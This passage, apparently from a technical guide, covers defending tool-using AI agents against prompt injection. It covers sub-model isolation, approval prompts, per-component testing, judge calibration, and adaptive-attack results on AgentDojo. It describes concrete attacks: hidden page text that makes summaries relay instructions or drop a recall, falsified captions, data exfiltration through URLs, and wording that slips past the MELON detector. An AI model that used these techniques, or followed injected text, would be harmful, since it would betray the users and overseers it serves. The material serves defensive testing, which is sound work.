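The researchers tried to exploit this by asking the worker to add an extra field containing the malicious instruction. Attack success rose from 0.78% to 1.43%. An automated attack, in which another model kept refining the instruction, reached 2.06% overall and 6.94% on banking tasks. Most attempts still failed, but a strict check of field names and types would be easy to add and would block both the extra field and the misplaced sentence. It would not block an instruction inside a text field such as the sales manager's name, but the harness could require that field to be short and reject web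 addresses in it.

The workers also have more privileges than a simple summariser needs. AgentSys doesn't validate calls that only read data, because they seem harmless. But a request for a web page can carry private data in its URL, as the attack on Gemini's browsing tool showed. A developer who adopts this design should treat any request to an outside server as risky.

### When the answer has to be free text

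Norholt's recall shows the drawback of fixed fields. The purchasing agent would learn from a yes/no answer that a recall exists, but not that it covers uprights from batch K4. A field for the batch number would solve this, but only if the developer or the agent had thought to include it beforehand. If the fields cover only price and load, the design leaves out the recall, as Norholt wanted.

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that fields are hard to specify for exploratory tasks. A partial remedy is to add a yes/no field for whether the page contains important information that doesn't fit the other fields. A "yes" would signal that the customer should open the page, though a malicious page could steer this answer too.

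Captioners have the same problem, because a photograph can show almost anything. A captioner that reads a load plate only needs to return one number, but a choice from a fixed list would usually be useless to a user who asks what is happening in a picture.

#### Returning quotations

A sub-model can point to the relevant passages instead of describing them. It returns each passage's start and end positions, and ordinary code copies the text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest a similar method for a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. The chatbot displays highlighted passages from the official leaflet, so it can't invent a dose. A manipulated model could still leave out a passage about who should not take the medicine.

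Their design assumes that the leaflets are trustworthy, but a supplier's page may not be. A passage copied from Norholt's page could be an instruction, so the harness should not give it to the outer agent. The code should also copy from the displayed page rather than the extracted text, which includes the hidden load limit.

#### Showing the text only to the user

In the dual-LLM pattern, the outer agent can have the harness show the user a summary that the agent never receives. The agent writes something like "Here is your summary:" followed by a variable name, and the harness replaces the variable with the summary on the user's screen. This suits tasks that end with a person reading the answer.

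The harness must keep the variable name, not the text, in the outer agent's conversation history. ChatGPT lacked this separation in Tenable's tests, so a malicious summary could take effect when the user sent their next message. A summariser that compacts the history must not receive the text either, or it could copy an instruction from it into the agent's context.

A summary hidden from the main model can still mislead the user. Costa and colleagues note that one malicious email could cause a summary of several emails to be empty. Willison describes an answer that persuades the user to paste encoded private data into the attacker's website, which works even if the harness has disabled every link. The isolation also ends if the user pastes text from the summary into a new message, because the main model then reads it.

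#### Asking for approval

The harness can also pause before a risky action and ask the user to approve it. This works best for rare decisions that the user can judge, such as whether to pay an account for the first time. Willison expects people to click "OK" without thinking if an assistant asks too often.

In the request, ordinary code should show the customer the actual account number, the amount and the email they came from. If the sub-model writes the explanation, the attacker may be able to influence what the customer reads. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that checking a message is harder through a voice assistant than on a screen, and that even careful users can miss data hidden in invisible characters.

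Xiang and colleagues argue that some decisions will always need a person, because a request can be ambiguous even to a perfect model. They suggest asking the person to make these decisions at the start of a task where possible. The customer could approve Norholt's account and a maximum amount once, and the agent could interrupt only for payments outside those limits.

### When a read fails

The sub-model may be unavailable, the server may return an error, or the answer may not fit the required type. If the outer agent responds by opening the page with another tool, the raw text enters its context and the isolation is lost. An attacker who controls the server can cause such a failure.

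The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that security researcher Johann Rehberger showed in August 2026 that a request to summarise a web page could lead Claude Code to run an attacker's code. According to Rehberger, Anthropic replied that the product was working as designed and that Auto Mode, the setting he had used, was "a convenience feature backed by a best-effort classifier", not a security guarantee. He recommends running coding agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to the computer and the network.

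FIDES provides some evidence of what happens when an agent can open hidden text, since its outer agent can expand a variable if it needs the contents. In Costa and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES without policies, compared with 152 against an ordinary agent. With policies, none succeeded. Once the agent had read untrusted text, the harness refused the tool calls that the policies reserved for trusted contexts.

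These counts leave out attacks that changed only the wording of an answer, which would include many false summaries. The tested version also didn't restrict answers to types such as yes or no, so the result supports the policies and variables but not the limits on capacity. Adding policies halved the share of tasks the ordinary agent completed, from 84% to 42%, averaged over the benchmark's four environments. FIDES completed 50% with policies, and its lead over the ordinary agent grew when a stronger reasoning model did the planning.

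A developer has two safe ways to handle a failed read. The harness can return a fixed error, such as "page unavailable", and block other routes to the raw page. Or it can let the outer agent read the page but withdraw its risky tools for the rest of that conversation. In either case, the harness should write the error message itself, because the server's message could contain an instruction.

Fixed error messages can leave an agent stuck. Xiang and colleagues describe an agent that fetches sales figures from a billing service whose web address has changed. An agent with a fixed plan would repeat the failed request, while a useful one would find the new address and revise its plan. But the new address comes from outside, so an attacker could supply a false one.

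One proposal is to have another model judge any change to the agent's plan without reading the page. This judge would receive only the user's task, the old plan and the proposed new step, in a structured form. An attacker would have less opportunity to persuade it, but it could still approve a plausible false address, so the harness should also restrict which servers the agent can contact. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require a change of plan or policy, so its completion rates are weak evidence of how well a fixed plan would cope with real failures.

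## How to test defences component by component

Before relying on any of these defences, a team has to find out how well it works in its own pipeline. The customer's engineers could attack the finished purchasing agent and count the harmful actions, but the count wouldn't show which component failed or which one prevented the harm. A component-by-component test has six steps:

1. List every internal call and the untrusted input it receives.
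2. Define what counts as relaying, falsifying and omitting for each call.
3. Run every case with and without the attack.
4. Save each intermediate output.
5. Swap one component at a time and repeat the runs.
6. Repeat the tests with an attacker who knows the defence.

### An example with a captioner and a summariser

Suppose Norholt's page gives the price and the recall as text but shows the load limit only on a plate in a photo. A summariser reads the text, a captioner reads the photo, and the purchasing agent works from their answers.

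| Component | Untrusted input | Where its output goes |
|---|---|---|
| Summariser | Text extracted from the page | Purchasing agent |
| Captioner | Product photo, after resizing | Purchasing agent |
| Purchasing agent | Summary, caption and tool results | Email and ordering systems |

The list should also include less obvious routes, such as error messages from the supplier's server and any fallback that opens the raw page. If sessions are long enough to be compacted, the compaction call needs its own row.

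One page is too small a test, so the engineers build 100 similar ones. For each, a person looks at the displayed page and photo and records the correct price, load limit and recall. The engineers can then define each failure before they see any results.

| Result | Attack | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Relaying | Hidden text asks buyers for their supplier contracts | The summary presents this as a step for the agent to take |
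| Falsifying | Small pixel changes make the plate read as 1,400 kg | The caption gives a different limit from the plate |
| Omitting | Hidden text tells the summariser to leave out the recall | The agent asked about restrictions, but the summary lacks the recall |

A summary that only reports that the seller asks for contracts belongs in a separate category, because it may be correct.

Each attacked page needs a clean version that is identical except that the attacker's material is removed. The question, models and settings stay the same, and every run starts in a fresh environment. A third version replaces the attack with harmless text of the same length to show whether length alone does damage, as it did in Chen's compaction tests.

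Suppose the recall is missing from 4 of the 100 clean summaries and 39 of the 100 attacked ones. (All results for this example are invented.) The engineers compare the two summaries of each page and find that 37 pages have the recall missing only from the attacked summary, 2 only from the clean one, and 2 from both. The attack raised omissions by 35 percentage points, and a split of 37 to 2 is very unlikely to occur by chance.

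### What the final attack success rate hides

The engineers also follow the other two attacks through the pipeline, with 100 runs of each.

| Stage reached | Request for contracts | False load limit |
|---|---|---|
| The sub-model received the attack | 70 | 100 |
| Its answer contained the instruction or false value | 28 | 40 |
| The agent tried the harmful action | 6 | 35 |
| The harmful action took place | 0 | 35 |

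The request for contracts has a final success rate of 0%, but the summariser received it in 70 runs and relayed it in 28 of them. A check on email recipients blocked the last six attempts. With a different agent or a second tool, the same summaries could cause a leak. In the 30 runs where the summariser didn't receive the request, the extractor had dropped the hidden text, and an attacker might avoid that by hiding it differently.

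Grading test outcomes gives more information than recording only whether an attack succeeded. *IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts outcomes into success, partial success, detected and ignored. It also counts the runs in which the attack succeeded and the agent still completed the user's task. On AgentDojo with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the attack succeeded in 47.8% of cases, and in 28.8% of cases the agent also completed the user's task. A team that checked only whether the user's task was completed would have missed more than half of the successful attacks.

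An intermediate measure can mislead if it is too narrow. Fei and colleagues tried a compaction prompt that suppressed identifiers such as account numbers. Policies derived from the resulting summaries may never name the attacker's account, but they still allowed the attacker's transfer in 41% of banking runs. Testers therefore need to record what a policy permits as well as which names appear in it.

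#### Swapping one component

To find the cause of the 35 unsafe orders, the engineers give the agent correct captions and change nothing else, and the number falls to 1. When they restore the bad captions and use a different model as the agent, it falls only to 31. This suggests that the captioner is the component to fix.

Replaying saved captions and summaries keeps the input identical in each comparison, since a model may write something different on every run. After swapping components one at a time, the team should test the combination it plans to use, because defences can interfere with one another.

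The same method works for the checks inside a defence. Fei and colleagues showed that all three checks in their witnessed-request gate are necessary by identifying, for each one, an attack that gets through without it.

### Measuring usefulness

A pipeline that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, so engineers also need other measurements from the same version of the pipeline.

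| Measure | How to count it | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion | Share of tasks done correctly, with and without an attack | An agent that refuses too much |
| Factual faithfulness | Share of claims that the displayed page or photo supports | Invented or planted facts |
| Retention of required facts | Share of the required facts present in the answer | A sanitiser that deletes recalls |
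| False alarms | Share of clean tasks that a guard interrupts | A detector that flags ordinary manuals |
| Delay | Median and slowest 5% of task times | Extra calls for every photo |
| Cost | Total spending divided by completed tasks | Repeated retries |

Test results have to report faithfulness and retention together, because a summary that gives only the correct price is entirely faithful but omits the recall notice. Copying the whole page keeps the notice, but also keeps any planted text. Dividing cost by completed tasks prevents a pipeline that fails quickly from looking cheap.

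### Checking a model judge

A program can check whether the number in a caption matches the plate, or whether a payee matches an approved account. Recognising a reworded instruction or a misleading paraphrase is harder, so developers often use another language model as a judge.

The choice of judge can change the result of a test. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with human verdicts on 596 answers to harmful requests. A classifier trained for this task detected 97.4% of the harmful answers, and 83.5% of the answers it flagged were harmful. Three small general-purpose models detected only 5.9%, 17.4% and 64.8% of the harmful answers. Using the weakest judge would therefore give an attack success rate less than a tenth of the classifier's on the same answers.

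Adding a refusal sentence before the harmful text made the general models miss between 39% and 88% of the cases they had correctly flagged. A summary that opens with a warning about suspicious content and then relays the instruction might mislead a judge in the same way. The classifier resisted such additions, but an attack calculated from its weights made it miss 21 of 30 cases it had correctly flagged. Gao did not test large closed models, which may be better judges.

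*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges' verdicts with 6,642 human labels and found that accuracy often fell close to chance on unfamiliar attacks and models. People labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged, so the sample was harder than usual. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports an experiment in which changing only the judges' prompt template shifted their robustness by up to 40 percentage points.

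A team can check its judge by having people label a random sample of outputs, including ones the judge didn't flag. The people should not know which defence produced each output. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using such a sample to estimate two numbers and correct the reported rate. For an omission judge, let q₁ be the share of real omissions it flags, q₀ the share of complete summaries it passes, and θ the true omission rate. The rate r that the judge reports is

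r = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (r + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

Suppose q₁ is 0.80 and q₀ is 0.95. If the judge reports omissions in 14% of summaries without a defence and 8% with it, the corrected rates are 12% and 4%. The defence prevented two thirds of the omissions, although the uncorrected rates would put the reduction at less than half.

This comparison assumes the judge is equally accurate in both conditions, but a defence may change how summaries are worded and so affect that accuracy. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one calibration for several models without justification. The engineers should therefore label a sample from each version of the pipeline and report a confidence interval that reflects the uncertainty in these labels.

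### What AgentDojo measures

AgentDojo is the most common benchmark for prompt injection against agents that use tools. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built it with 97 user tasks and 629 security cases in four settings: office work, Slack messaging, travel and banking. It has three measures:

- task completion without an attack
- task completion under attack, without harmful side effects
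- the share of security cases in which the attacker's goal is reached

Debenedetti and colleagues used programs, not a model, to check the agent's answer and the final state of the simulated accounts, because an attack strong enough to hijack the agent might also hijack a model judging it.

AgentDojo's standard benchmark has no separate summariser and no images for a captioner. Some of its tasks involve summarising, such as describing a day's appointments, but the agent writes the summary itself. A developer can add a summariser, since AgentDojo accepts custom pipelines, but the scores would still cover only the final result. With the 100 test pages in the example, the developer can check every intermediate answer for the required facts.

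Scores from different studies may also be based on different cases. Some researchers use 80 AgentDojo cases, others 389 or 949, so a lower attack rate in one paper doesn't necessarily mean a better defence.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

A defence can block every attack in a fixed collection because its designers knew what those attacks looked like. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) gave attackers time to adapt to 12 published defences. Most of the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences.

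The defences included prompts such as spotlighting, trained models such as StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, detectors such as PIGuard, and methods with a hidden test, such as DataSentinel. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each one. Their automated attacks all repeat a loop of proposing texts, scoring them, selecting the best and using those to improve the next attempt. They used four methods:

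- **Gradients:** a program uses the model's weights to calculate which tokens to change.
- **Reinforcement learning:** an attacking model receives rewards for better attacks and updates its own weights.
- **Search:** a language model rewrites promising earlier attempts, up to 800 times per case.
- **People:** more than 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes.

The table gives some of the search results on AgentDojo. The first three columns of figures are for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

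| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Fixed attack succeeded | Search attack succeeded | Search attack on GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Protect AI detector | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so a 0% attack success rate with a defence would not have shown that the defence worked. Training a model to resist prompt injection did not make it safe either. Meta-SecAlign's reported attack success rate on AgentDojo was 2%, but it rose to 96% under the search attack.

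MELON runs the agent twice, once with the user's request and once with a request to summarise the tool results instead. It raises an alarm if both runs make the same tool call. Attackers who knew about this check told the model to ignore their instruction if it was only summarising, which raised their success rate from 76% to 95% with Llama 3.3 70B. The same text can therefore harm an agent without harming a summariser, which is another reason to test each separately.

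People were better attackers than the search program. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 cases where both tried, while the program succeeded in 69%. This compares many people with one run of the program, but the best individual who attempted all 29 cases also did better, at 75%.

Automated attackers can exploit the scoring instead of the defence. When one attacker received points for making a model likely to output a certain phrase, it learned to repeat the phrase many times. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their attacks by hand, and the customer's engineers would need to do the same.

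These success rates come from tests with determined attackers who had a large budget and, in some tests, access to a detector's confidence scores, so they are not estimates of how often an ordinary malicious page would succeed. Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and other designs that plan before reading outside text, because the attacks were bound to fail in most of the test cases they chose.

### Adaptive testing in 2026

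*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) made adaptive testing easier to run and repeat, and included CaMeL among the defences tested. The attacker doesn't know which defence is present or what the user will ask. It plants one text that must work across several requests, and learns only how often that text succeeded. A language model then diagnoses the failures and writes a new version. This process runs for six rounds.

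The tests covered ten defences and five main models. The table shows some of the results with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. ROPE traces the source of sensitive values, such as payees, and blocks a tool call if those values come from untrusted text.

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0% | 28.0% |
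| DataFilter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0% | 0% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |

The filters lost much of their apparent protection, while defences that restrict actions or track the source of values held up better. In one case, PIGuard removed an obvious instruction from a bill but let through a version rewritten to look like ordinary payment details, and the agent paid the attacker.

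The adaptive rate is sometimes lower than the fixed one because Ma and colleagues required every reported attack to be new. A real attacker could use whichever kind of attack works better, so a defender should report the higher rate.

With PIGuard in place, the attack succeeded in 54.2% of cases (from a sample of only 24) when the user left the choice of action to a document, compared with 17.3% when the request specified everything. A test for the purchasing agent should therefore include both a specific request, such as "order 20 bays at €140 each", and an open-ended one, such as "do whatever the supplier's notice requires".

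More information didn't always help the attacker. When the attacker's language model also received PIGuard's scores and the reason for each failure, the attack's success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%, because the model optimised for passing the filter and wrote less persuasive instructions. A team should run the attack both with and without this information.

Ma and colleagues left out the office tasks, which their agents often couldn't do, and gave no confidence intervals. Newer models were harder to attack, and attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 without a defence succeeded only 1.8% of the time. But six rounds is not many. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) allowed hundreds of attempts per case and broke more than 70% of AgentDojo cases on Qwen3.6-35B, compared with 10.4% for the fixed attack.

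The witnessed-request gate withstood eight tailored attacks and is among the strongest defences with 2026 results from adaptive testing, but it wouldn't correct a false load limit in a caption.

### Small samples and untried attacks

If no attack succeeds in n trials, the true success rate may still be well above zero. The usual normal approximation then wrongly gives a confidence interval of zero width. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using that approximation with fewer than a few hundred cases.

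The Wilson interval is a better choice. It contains every true rate p that lies within z standard errors of the observed rate p̂:

(p̂ − p)² ≤ z²p(1 − p)/n

With no successes, p̂ is 0. Dividing by p and rearranging gives the upper end of the interval:

p ≤ z²/(n + z²)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96.

| Trials without a success | Upper end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 3 | 56% |
| 20 | 16% |
| 40 | 9% |
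| 100 | 4% |
| 381 | 1% |

None of Fei and colleagues' 40 attacked runs succeeded through the gate, but that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 9% on such tasks. Three runs without a success are compatible with an attack that works more than half the time.

The formula assumes independent trials. Repeated summaries of one page are not independent, so the engineers should count pages, or use a method that groups all runs of one page. They should also decide in advance how to handle crashes and time-outs. The evaluation code for *SecPO* (2026), a newer training-based defence, calculates a total only if each of its 80 task pairs appears exactly once, so missing runs can't improve the score unnoticed.

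A confidence interval covers only the attacks that the team tried. Even if one hidden instruction failed 381 times, the team would learn nothing about altered photos or a differently worded instruction. Damianakis and Psounis therefore report both the success rate and technique coverage, which is the share of known attack techniques that worked at least once. Their program writes an attack for each of 132 techniques, such as faking the source of a text, disguising its wording or inventing a reason to comply, and then improves the attacks that fail.

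A Google test shows why a general search for attacks isn't enough. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of cases after 150 attempts. When the attacker could use only text that imitated a new turn in the conversation, the model withstood it in just 36%. The general search could have used the same technique but didn't make full use of it.
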